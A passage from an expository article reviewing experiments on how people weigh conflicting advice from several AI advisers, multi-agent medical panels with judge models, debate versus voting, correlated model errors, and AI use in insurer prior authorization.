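Participants were right 64% of the time on average before seeing any advice. On the income task, they reached 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, the medians were 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Participants with five advisers did not do significantly better than those with one on any task, although the difference on dating was close to significant. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have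 missed a small benefit from the larger panel.

### Unanimous and divided panels

The table shows how often participants switched to the panel majority's answer when their own first answer differed from it. Switching corrected a mistake if the majority was right and introduced one if it was wrong.

| Panel | Income: gave up right answer | Income: gave up wrong answer | Reoffending: gave up right answer | Reoffending: gave up wrong answer | Dating: gave up right answer | Dating: gave up wrong answer |
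|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51% | 59% | 27% | 36% | 44% | 42% |
| Three, unanimous | 79% | 90% | 58% | 54% | 68% | 59% |
| Three, split 2 to 1 | 40% | 46% | 25% | 31% | 35% | 37% |
| Five, unanimous | 80% | 99% | 42% | 68% | 56% | 63% |
| Five, split 4 to 1 | 49% | 80% | 50% | 35% | 38% | 43% |
| Five, split 3 to 2 | 32% | 31% | 16% | 22% | 33% | 24% |

When three advisers were unanimously wrong, participants abandoned 68% of their right answers, averaged over the three tasks. When one adviser took the participant's side, the figure fell to 33%. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a single dissenter weakens a panel's influence. The evidence is stronger for panels of three than for panels of five. With five advisers, one dissenter made people less likely to switch overall on two of the tasks, but the drop in abandoned right answers was statistically significant only on the income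 task, and only between unanimous panels and those split 3 to 2.

Dissent did much less to help people work out who was right. When a panel of three unanimously disagreed with them, people gave up 68% of their wrong answers and 68% of their right ones. When the panel split 2 to 1, they gave up an average of 38% of their wrong answers and 33% of their right ones. Unanimous panels of five were a partial exception, since people followed those panels more often when the panels were right. These figures are shaky, though, because they vary so much between participants that many people probably saw only one or two cases in which all five advisers were wrong.

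Following unanimous panels improved accuracy on two of the tasks because the panels were usually right. This is a sensible policy on average, but a person who follows it can't catch errors that all the advisers share.

When three advisers split 2 to 1, people changed their judgments about as much as they did with one adviser, or slightly less. That is the right response if the advisers err independently and every case is equally hard. The disputed profiles were probably harder than average, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people weighed the votes reasonably well, even if they could not judge the case itself any better.

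When panels split 3 to 2, accuracy did not improve significantly on any task. On the income task, participants' confidence also fell from 3.79 to 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from reading five conflicting explanations. Alternatively, the majority may have been no more accurate than the participants, since the closest votes probably came on the hardest profiles. Showing some people only the vote count and others all five explanations would help distinguish between these causes.

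### Pressure or evidence

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the influence of unanimous panels partly to pressure to conform. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave an obviously wrong answer in 37% of trials because everyone else in the room had given it. One participant in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring". Among people who saw five advisers on the reoffending task, those who felt more pressure switched their answers more often.

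But that link with pressure was significant in only one of the six groups with several advisers, and average pressure ratings were between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6. Unlike Asch's participants, who could see the right answer for themselves, these participants faced uncertain questions on which each adviser was somewhat more accurate than they were, so deferring to several advisers was often reasonable. Some wrote that they had simply thought in terms of a majority vote.

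The other 88 participants saw panels of three advisers made to seem human, with faces, names and a conversational tone. On average, these features made participants neither more accurate nor more inclined to follow the advice.

### A second opinion that disagrees

Earlier experiments tested a simpler conflict, between one AI and one other opinion. For *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments, with 428, 516 and 336 participants, in which American crowd workers decided whether film reviews were positive or negative. Every participant received advice from an AI that was right about 15 of the 20 reviews. Some also saw a second opinion from other crowd workers who had already judged the same reviews. The researchers sorted these earlier workers into groups that agreed with the AI on 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

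Second opinions made people follow fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also reject more of its right ones. In the first experiment, with the workers who agreed most often with the AI, the changes were about 12 and 6 percentage points, respectively. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, people avoided errors on about 3% of all reviews and made new ones on about 4.6%. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. If people always reacted this way, such second opinions would help only with an AI that was right less than about 66% of the time.

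A second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people less likely to follow it, whether the AI was right or wrong. Lu and colleagues' statistical model implies that, with no second opinion, a typical participant followed the AI 87% of the time when it was right and 79% of the time when it was wrong. When someone from a group that usually agreed with the AI disagreed with it on that review, those figures fell to 67% and 55%.

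Judging by the agreement figures, the workers who disagreed most with the AI judged only 42% of the reviews correctly, which is worse than guessing. Their disagreement still made people distrust an AI that judged 75% correctly.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the same opinions came from another AI. The label made no significant difference. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions.

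In the third experiment, people saw a second opinion only if they clicked a button, and about a third did so at least once. The 31 who requested opinions from the group that usually agreed with the AI followed 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 61% among similar people without the button, and did not reject significantly more of its right ones. This is promising, but the researchers could match people only on traits they had reported, and those who asked for opinions may have differed in other ways. Overall, people who had the button, whether or not they used it, still rejected more of the AI's right answers than people without it.

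*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) describes an experiment in which people trying to spot fake reviews saw an explanation from a model that disagreed with their AI adviser. Over-reliance on the adviser fell without a significant loss of accuracy. Reported trust in the adviser was also lower than in any other condition.

The film reviews were 280 to 300 words long, and participants spent an average of 5 to 8 seconds on each, so few can have read them properly. Participants earned a bonus of five cents for each correct answer if they did well enough overall. Lu and colleagues point out that these conditions resemble those of people who label data for AI companies. Surgeons work under different conditions, and people who had read the reviews might have judged better which opinion was right.

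### Agreement that proves nothing

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond when they can see AI assessments agree. Their 240 participants, all in Germany or Austria, judged whether the prices in used-car adverts were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had assessed each car three times, using the photographs, the written details, and both together. All participants received the combined assessment as advice, and half also saw the other two.

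The researchers chose the adverts so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial assessments agreed. Agreement therefore gave participants no reason to trust the advice more.

| Partial assessments | What participants did | Advice only | Partial assessments also shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agree | Rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
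| Disagree | Followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagree | Rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People followed the advice more when they saw that the two assessments agreed, whether or not the advice was right, but seeing a disagreement had almost no effect. Showing the agreement raised accuracy on those adverts by 3.8 percentage points, but only because the advice was usually right. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, it would have made their decisions worse. Over all the adverts, accuracy rose by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

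The two assessments also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice, and the participants had no way to measure this risk. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) summarises earlier research by Kim and colleagues, which found that people are more sensitive to whether a language model's answers are consistent than to whether they are correct. People who judge answers by their consistency are likely to miss errors that the answers share.

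Disagreement carried no information in this experiment, so participants were right to ignore it. The result therefore doesn't show that people ignore useful warnings. In working systems, disagreement between components often signals a likely error. Participants never learned which of their decisions had been correct, but someone who saw the results of hundreds of cases might learn to use disagreement.

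### Why disagreement mattered in one experiment and not another

The last two sets of results seem at first to conflict. In the film experiments, disagreement made people distrust the AI, but agreement did not make them trust it more. With the car adverts, agreement made people trust the AI more, but disagreement did not make them distrust it.

Much of the difference may come from how many answers participants saw on each side. A second opinion that contradicts the AI's answer creates a tie. The car experiment had only two possible answers, so when the partial assessments disagreed, one of them had to match the combined advice. Participants therefore saw two answers against one, as with a panel split 2 to 1. Such a panel influenced Tsuchiya and Baba's participants about as much as a single adviser did. The system had also already combined the assessments into one recommendation, so the conflict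 may have looked settled.

In the film experiments, an agreeing second opinion did not increase trust, which vote counting does not explain. People already followed the AI most of the time, which left less room for an increase. They had also seen second opinions contradict the AI on other reviews, and Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the overall rate of disagreement as a rough measure of the AI's accuracy. Attention may also have mattered, because the car experiment made everyone look at each advert for at least 20 seconds.

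### Physicians and a list of options

All these tasks had two possible answers, and none required professional expertise. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 American critical care physicians on written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the physician chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Five specialists had rated every combination beforehand.

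One AI system gave the advice, ranking treatments by how many similar past patients had died. In records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes overall than the original doctors' decisions, but the advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. The researchers deliberately used complex cases. Each physician saw the advice in one of three forms and also decided one case without it.

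| Advice | Physicians who chose a top-rated treatment | Expected share if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. Their advantage over physicians without advice was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that the AI improved care. Notably, the physicians who saw one recommendation did much better than the advice itself.

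The physicians managed this partly by adapting the recommendation. When it was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, for instance by accepting the suggested fluids but changing the drugs. These neighbouring choices were far more likely to be top-rated than choices further away. Participants with only two possible answers can't compromise in this way, which may partly explain why the physicians look so much more capable than the crowd workers. Even so, a recommendation made the physicians more likely to choose exactly that treatment, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

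The options to consider come closest in this experiment to advice from several advisers, because they showed the physician rival treatments at once. One physician complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". The options to avoid steered physicians away from good treatments that the AI had wrongly listed as risky.

Sivaraman and colleagues had expected less prescriptive advice to leave more room for independent thought. They now suspect that a single recommendation was easier to take in, so physicians could focus on the patient. That fits the trouble people had with five explanations, but not the benefit of three advisers over one. The difference may be that a panel's vote shows which answer has more support, while a list of options presented with similar confidence gives the reader little basis for choosing.

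### Can the person in charge resolve the conflict?

A person who resolves conflicts between AI advisers well should make better decisions than the AI would alone. The table compares the two where the experiments allow it.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, three advisers | about 64% | 70% each | 73.7% |
| Dating, three advisers | about 64% | 70% each | 68% |
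| Film reviews, second opinion on request | about 64% | 75% | 73% |
| Car prices, all displays | not measured | 75% | 62% to 67% |
| Sepsis, one recommendation | 47% | 32% | 56% |

The 64% for the first two tasks is an average that includes reoffending. The figure for film reviews comes from the 34 people whose judgments served as the second opinions. The 73% for film reviews covers only the 31 people who asked for an opinion from the group that usually agreed with the AI.

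On car prices, participants would have done better to follow the advice every time, because when they rejected it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. On sepsis, the physicians were better than the AI, at least on the cases the researchers had chosen, and better by an even wider margin than the advice they received. So the person in charge seems to be most useful when she knows something that the advisers do not. For example, a surgeon can settle a dispute between two scan readers if she can examine the patient or order a biopsy. If she has only their two readings, she is in much the same position as the people who spent seven seconds on a film review.

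A majority vote would often do at least as well as people do when they choose which advisers to follow. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which simple averages and votes usually did better than people's own choices.

Other conflicts have no correct answer. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured 121 people's values with a questionnaire and gave them advice from three AIs on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. When participants chose an AI to consult, 40% of their choices went to the one that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. Each of the other two, including one that appealed to their values and recommended what those values favoured, received about 30%. People who can pick their adviser therefore do not always pick the one that confirms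 their view. Participants were warier of letting an AI act for them, rejecting all three in 38% of choices, compared with 12% when choosing one to consult.

### Showing dissent, and answering for the display

Researchers disagree about what to show users. Tsuchiya and Baba would display minority views prominently so that people reconsider. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate parts of a system's advice only when they conflict, so that agreement does not inspire unearned trust. This might work at first, but regular users would soon learn that the parts agree whenever they are hidden. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) recommends that clinicians see unresolved conflicts and count a repeated answer as a second opinion only if the later adviser has re-examined the evidence.

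A more useful display would show how past disagreements turned out. A surgeon told only that the scan readers disagree learns little, but if she also sees that the hospital's preferred reader was right in 60 of the last 100 such disputes, she knows roughly how much to trust it and whether a biopsy is worthwhile. Mishra and colleagues recommend testing something similar, and a hospital could get these figures from the same records it would use to check a voting formula.

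Decision-makers may also worry about how rejecting a recommendation will look. Clinicians in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, liked clear recommendations but feared the legal consequences of disagreeing with one that stayed in the patient's record. One of the sepsis physicians felt that "someone else was watching over me". In that case the feeling prompted more thought, but a physician who could be sued might choose whichever treatment is easiest to defend. None of these experiments could test this, because nobody in them treated a real patient or had to answer for a bad result.

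Tsuchiya and Baba asked their participants whether the AI was responsible for the outcome. The average answers were between 1 and 1.7 on a scale where 6 meant strong agreement. People mostly regarded the decisions as their own, including those who had given up right answers because a panel was unanimous. The screen's designers also had a part in those decisions. In the car experiment, people rejected 37.5% of wrong advice, but only 25% when the screen showed two extra lines of output that agreed. A hospital that shows its surgeons a unanimous panel should therefore be able to explain why it displays the votes that way and say whether it has checked that the advisers are independent.

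## Panels of AI models with an AI judge

People may struggle to use five conflicting explanations, so some systems add a judge model that reads the other models' outputs. The judge may summarise their disagreement, or settle it and return a single answer. A user who relies on the judge's output has less to read but may never learn what the other models disagreed about.

### Council: two reports and a summary

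Microsoft launched a feature of this kind, called Council, in March 2026. It is part of Researcher, an AI agent that searches the web and a user's work files and writes reports. The company's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), describes how it works:

1. The user asks a question and selects Council.
2. A model from Anthropic and a model from OpenAI research the question at the same time, and each writes a complete report.
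3. A judge model reads both reports and writes a cover letter. This covers the main findings, where the reports agree, where they differ and what each one adds.
4. The user chooses one of the reports or combines them.

According to Microsoft's user instructions, Council is available only to members of an early-access programme and keeps both full reports alongside the summary. Two reports cannot produce a majority, so the user still has to settle any conflict.

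The announcement also reports a benchmark gain for Critique, a separate feature launched the same day, in which one model drafts a report and a second model checks and improves it. On 100 research tasks, Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in the benchmark's original paper, a research tool from Perplexity. It also beat Researcher running a single model, by 2.58 points on factual accuracy and by slightly more on depth and presentation. These results are good evidence for having a second model revise a draft, but they don't apply to Council, for which the announcement gives no test results. The grader was an OpenAI model and Critique uses OpenAI models, so a more independent grader would make Critique's results more convincing.

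### A panel of medical specialists

Medical panels usually go further and return one answer. MedAgents, a research system, imitates a hospital meeting:

1. The system picks medical specialties that seem relevant and assigns each one to an AI agent.
2. Each agent analyses the case and answers the question.
3. A coordinating agent merges their answers into one report.
4. The specialists review the report and accept it or object.
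5. If they do not all agree, the process repeats, up to a fixed number of rounds.
6. A decision-making agent issues the final answer.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* follows one MedAgents case from start to finish. The question was whether a scan showed enlarged ventricles, fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The system selected Radiology, Internal Medicine and Cardiology agents, the last perhaps because the heart also has chambers called ventricles. The Radiology agent reported enlarged ventricles and a possible "mass effect", meaning something may be pressing on the brain. The other two described the ventricles as normal.

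The coordinator wrote in its report that the agents disagreed and that expertise in imaging was relevant. It still chose "normal" as the panel's final answer because two of the three agents had chosen it. The correct answer was "enlarged".

The two votes for "normal" were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because every agent on a panel in the audit ran on the same language model. The Radiology and Cardiology agents differed only in their instructions. Counting their votes could not show which description was right, but another look at the scan might have.

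### Ten ways a panel can fail

The researchers released the audit in October 2025 and later expanded it with newer models. The expanded version covers six systems, each tested on six sets of multiple-choice medical questions, three using text and three using images. For each kind of question, the researchers ran the panels on four language models in turn, for a total of 14,400 cases.

To decide what to look for, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label problems in 720 records of panel discussions. Two clinical experts then sorted the labels into ten classes of failure. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked every case for these failures.

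| Stage | Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | Misreading or inventing facts | 16.63% |
| Reading the case | Ignoring the image or the question | 4.59% |
| Discussion | Recruiting the wrong specialty | 22.71% |
| Discussion | Giving generic answers in a specialist role | 42.73% |
| Discussion | Repeating earlier views | 98.42% |
| Discussion | Leaving contradictory claims unresolved | 9.33% |
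| Decision | Overruling a correct minority | 5.11% |
| Decision | Deferring to a role or to impressive wording | 28.76% |
| Decision | Ignoring contradictions between supporting reasons | 5.48% |
| Decision | Changing the answer between rounds without new evidence | 18.53% |

Some rates cover only the systems or cases in which the failure was possible. The last rate, for example, is based on 545 cases that went to more than one round.

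The 98.42% is less alarming than it looks, because a case counted if the failure happened even once. An agent that agreed with a correct answer but added no evidence counted as repeating earlier views, which is harmless unless somebody treats the repetition as confirmation.

The audit relied on a judge model, so clinical experts checked 400 of the model's verdicts. They rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had flagged, about a quarter, and found 6 failures among the 200 steps it had passed. The audit's percentages are therefore best read as rough estimates.

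### Minorities, authorities and matching answers

A correct minority was overruled in 5.11% of cases, but most cases had no correct minority to overrule. Among cases that went to a second or third round, the rate was between 17% and 19% at each step where an agent merged the answers or made a decision.

Deference to authority was much more common. One question described a baby who was healthy at birth but developed vomiting, seizures and jaundice after starting baby food. Agents labelled Pediatrics, Genetics and Neonatology all diagnosed galactosaemia, an inability to process a sugar found in milk. The coordinator's report cited the agreement of "all three specialists" and accepted the diagnosis. But a baby with galactosaemia would normally fall ill on milk, before starting solid food. The correct diagnosis was an inability to process fructose.

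The coordinator would have been right to defer to the specialist in the case of the ventricles, but deferring to specialists led it to the wrong answer in the case of the baby. Telling a judge model to trust experts more, or less, would therefore help in one case and hurt in the other. The coordinator needed to go back to the evidence in both cases.

In the audit, deference grew as discussion continued, from 35% of the coordinators' first reports to 63% of their second and 69% of their third. Only about 310 of some 4,800 first reports led to a second, and those cases were presumably harder or more disputed than the rest, so the increase may not mean that discussion made the coordinators worse.

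Matching answers can also hide a disagreement. Three agents had to identify which group of lymph nodes counts as distant from an oesophageal cancer, and all chose the same option. But the Internal Medicine agent treated groups 1 to 20 as nearby, with a possible exception for group 1, while the Surgery agent treated group 20 as distant. The coordinator dismissed this as a difference in terminology, and the shared answer was wrong. A vote count would show perfect agreement, even though the agents' reasons contradicted each other.

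### Panels compared with one model

These failures would matter less if panels still gave better answers. The audit compared each panel with the same language model answering alone. The table combines results across all models and question sets, with 2,395 answers per row.

| System | How it reaches an answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Answers alone | 73.7% |
| MAC | General experts discuss until a supervisor finds agreement | 74.3% |
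| ColaCare | Specialists review a coordinator's draft, then a decision-maker rules | 74.3% |
| MDAgents | One agent takes easy cases, and specialists or teams take harder ones | 74.0% |
| ReConcile | Agents discuss, then vote with weights for confidence | 73.6% |
| MedAgents | Recruited specialists review a coordinator's draft | 73.3% |
| HealthcareAgent | Safety reviewers check a first analysis before a final decision | 70.2% |

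Five of the six systems came within a percentage point of the single model. HealthcareAgent did clearly worse.

Some panels scored much higher than a single model on particular sets of questions. ColaCare raised a small Qwen model's score on one set of medical images from 77% to 87%, and ReConcile raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on another from 69% to 79%. On the hardest text questions, Gemini scored 66% alone and between 69% and 73% in all six systems. But the largest losses were 14 points. With 144 comparisons of only about 100 questions each, chance probably exaggerates the best and worst results.

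*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) supports panels more strongly, especially when the individual models are weaker than the best available. The audit's results only partly match this pattern. Compared with working alone, the small Qwen models scored higher in four of the six systems, and GPT-5.2 scored lower in all six. But Gemini, which had the highest score alone, also improved slightly in five. A hospital would therefore have to test a panel with the model it plans to use.

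A judge can also side with a minority that is correct. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes cases in which most specialist agents rejected a correct diagnosis, but an agent acting as the attending physician (the senior doctor in charge) restored it after considering the minority's reasons. The panel in the ventricles case needed this kind of review. However, a few chosen cases can't show how often such a judge would also overturn a correct majority.

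### Discussion or a simple vote

Comparing a panel with a single answer can make discussion look better than it is, because a majority vote alone could account for any gain. A fairer test compares discussion with a vote among the same agents.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran this test in *Debate or Vote* with five copies of a small language model. The questions covered arithmetic, mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and judgments about which of two replies people would prefer. Each discussion lasted two, three or five rounds and ended with a vote. The table shows average accuracy across seven sets of questions.

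| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Discussion in which agents see every answer | 70.5% to 73.8% | 67.6% to 69.3% |
| Discussion in which agents see only some answers | 71.6% to 73.3% | 67.5% to 69.9% |
| Discussion through a central agent that merges the answers | 65.5% to 66.7% | 56.7% to 60.9% |

Voting did best with both models. The method most like a panel with a judge, in which a central agent merges the answers, did worse than one agent alone. Much of the shortfall with Qwen came from arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and the central-agent method only 43% to 55%. The central agent was as weak as the agents whose answers it merged, so a stronger judge model might do better. With a larger model, voting and the best discussion methods scored almost the same on two sets of questions.

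Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model in which an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose it starts with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It hears one answer from a similar agent and adds a ball for that answer. With probability 0.6 the answer is right and the belief rises to 7/11. With probability 0.4 it is wrong and the belief falls to 6/11. The average result is

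0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

During discussion, the agents' belief in the right answer can rise or fall, but its expected next value always equals its current one. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Discussion may convert some agents to the right answer, but on average it leads as many to abandon it.

This argument depends on agents counting each other's answers without judging the reasons. If good reasons persuade more agents than bad ones, discussion can improve the group's answer. When Choi and colleagues made agents keep any right answer they reached, discussion easily beat voting, but doing this requires already knowing the answers. Telling agents to favour the majority's view was feasible and improved discussion, but on average the results were still slightly worse than an ordinary vote.

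*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this model with a theory by Hu and colleagues, in which agents treat one another's answers as clues to an underlying concept and discussion can beat a vote under certain conditions. The two theories make different assumptions, so both can be right. Discussion is more useful when one agent has information that the others need, such as a test result they haven't seen.

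Agents also have to say when they disagree. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) compared agents' private answers with those they gave the group, and used the rate of withheld disagreement to help predict when discussion would beat a vote. A group can therefore appear to agree while some agents still favour another answer.

Medicine was an exception in Choi and colleagues' experiments. Copies of one model, given different roles such as doctor and psychologist, answered 84.2% of professional medical questions correctly after discussion and 82.4% by vote, a difference of only about five questions. *HCP-MAD* (2026), which combines different models and weights their votes after debate, reports 54.04% on a difficult science test, against 52.53% for a simple majority vote. These percentages match the 198-question version of the test, which would make the gain three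 questions.

The audit includes cases where discussion helped and cases where it harmed. One question was whether inserting a breathing tube is harder in a helicopter. An agent first answered no because success rates did not differ significantly. On review, it pointed out that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss two misplaced tubes, and changed to the correct answer. In another case, an agent correctly identified a bone but mistook a label in the photograph for a surgical clamp. The discussion did not correct the mistake, and the panel unanimously chose the wrong answer.

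Discussion can make agreement less informative even when it does not reduce accuracy. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that debate improved little on the agents' initial majority vote and made them more likely to fail together. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) found that after models consult one another on medical questions, their agreement is a weaker guide to which cases need a human. A hospital that sends only disputed cases to a specialist should therefore measure disagreement before the models consult one another.

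### How often different models err together

Using models from different companies may not prevent shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined errors across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. Part of the overlap may arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but that would not make the agreement any safer to rely on.

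Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The same formula implies that adding similar models could never bring the total above about 2.6.

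All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent voters with similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The full panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best member beat the panel. The test may understate the models' accuracy somewhat, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed on many of the items. Kohli also identified the best model after seeing the results, whereas a buyer would have to choose beforehand.

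Mixing model families helps, but perhaps less than buyers expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they will both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate to 10% reduces it to 4.2%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36.

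Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 models, using each model's internal activity to judge which claims it accepted. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That rate rose slightly when the researchers read the same activity another way. A hospital should therefore choose accurate models first and then test whether they make different mistakes, since choosing different brands does not guarantee that they will.

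The same paper describes a test that needs no answer key. The user asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must both be wrong about the same one. The test misses any error that both models make consistently.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) looked at the worst case, in which every model fails. All 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). Neither a vote nor a judge that only picks among the models' answers could have solved them. A judge that works out its own answer might solve them, but it would then be another adviser.

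A judge could still improve results considerably on other questions. On a harder test with 15 models, the best model scored 85%, but at least one model was right on 97% of the questions. The difficulty is knowing which one. On an easier mix of questions, Chen gave GPT-5-mini each question and a description of the models' strengths and asked it to choose a model. It chose the best overall model every time, so it did no better than using that model alone. A judge that reads the answers has more information. Chen also found that, at equal quality, combining models that make different mistakes works better than combining repeated answers from one model.

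### The judge's summary is also advice

A judge model can influence the decision even when it only summarises the reports and doesn't pick an answer. Suppose two reports both recommend surgery but differ on the risk of bleeding. A summary might begin "Both reports recommend surgery" or "The reports differ on a serious risk". Both sentences are true, but the second gives the surgeon more reason to stop and check.

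The judge model also has weaknesses. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, that model overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because it gave them credit for mistakes it also made. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own were mistaken. A judge that reads the arguments may do better than one that only compares answers, but it could still favour a convincing mistake. Microsoft's announcement does not name Council's judge model. If the judge comes from Anthropic or OpenAI, it is related to the model that wrote one of the two reports.

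Council at least lets a user check the summary against the original answers, which is impossible with a medical panel that returns only "normal". If a surgeon relies on that result, it would be unfair to blame her for missing a warning that the software left out. The company that chose the judge model, wrote its instructions and designed the screen should explain why she did not see the warning, and the hospital should explain why it bought a system that hides disagreement.

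Including the dissent gives the surgeon a fairer chance only if she is likely to see it. A vendor could put the Radiology agent's finding on the tenth page of a log and later point out that it was available. This would also create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. When the judge model rejects a serious warning, the warning and the reason for rejecting it should appear next to the recommendation.

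### Keeping the overruled view

Besides unresolved conflicts, the audit recommends showing clinicians a panel's evidence, votes, dissenting reasons and changes between rounds. Its cases, and the research on discussion, suggest what a hospital should save for anyone who reviews the decision later:

- **Each agent's first answer and reasons**, saved before it saw anyone else's. Later answers may reflect pressure from the group.
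- **The original scan or text.** Without the photograph, nobody could tell that the "surgical clamp" was a label.
- **The model, version and instructions behind each role.** These would show that three apparent specialists were one model.
- **Every draft, objection and change of answer**, with any new evidence that led to the change.
- **The final votes and the judge model's reason** for rejecting each minority view.
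- **What the doctor saw**, including anything available only by opening another page.

A reviewer of the ventricles case could use these records to find the Radiology agent's warning, compare it with the scan and see that the coordinator had relied on a two-to-one vote. A reviewer who had only the final answer would think the whole panel had found nothing wrong.

The reviewer can ask whether the judge model's stated reason would have justified the decision, even if that reason does not reflect how the model reached its answer. "Two of three agents agreed" would not have justified it, because all three agents were the same model and one had reported a possible danger that the others had not addressed.

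## The hospital's AI against the insurer's AI

The models on a medical panel usually serve the same organisation, but in American health care, a hospital's software and an insurer's software often advise on the same treatment. The two organisations' interests conflict because the hospital earns money if the treatment goes ahead and the insurer has to pay for it.

The first dispute is usually over prior authorization, in which a doctor asks the insurer to agree to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. A second can follow when the insurer reviews the bill. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) that 84% of 93 surveyed insurers used AI or machine learning for some purpose. It also reports that hospitals use AI to write notes, requests and bills, and that patients can use it to write appeals. PYMNTS's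 *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* cites company forecasts that AI will save the insurer UnitedHealth nearly $1 billion in 2026 and the hospital chain HCA about $400 million.

### From request to appeal

A hypothetical 74-year-old man is recovering from a stroke, and his doctor wants to send him to an inpatient rehabilitation facility for intensive therapy. He belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer manages the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance for people who are disabled or at least 65.

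| Step | What happens | Who could explain it to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The hospital's software drafts the request from the doctor's notes and suggests diagnosis codes | The doctor, for the treatment; the billing staff, for the codes, if they checked them |
| Recommendation | The insurer's software compares the request with the coverage rules and recommends approval or denial | The insurer, if the software records which rule the request failed |
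| Signature | A clinician working for the insurer signs the denial | That clinician, if she read the patient's record |
| Appeal | The insurer looks at the case again | Whoever reconsidered the case |
| Independent review | If the insurer upholds its denial, an outside body reviews it | The outside reviewer, for the new ruling only |
| Payment | After any treatment, the insurer reviews the bill and its codes | The billing staff and the insurer, each for their own part |

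The doctor can explain why the man needs therapy, but not why the insurer refused to pay for it. Federal rules require a health professional to review any Medicare Advantage denial based on medical necessity, so the insurer can always name a reviewer. But the reviewer can explain the denial only if she did more than accept the software's recommendation.

The man's chances at each step are fairly well known. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises two reports by the health department's inspector general on care after a hospital stay. The table gives the reports' percentages as outcomes per 100 requests.

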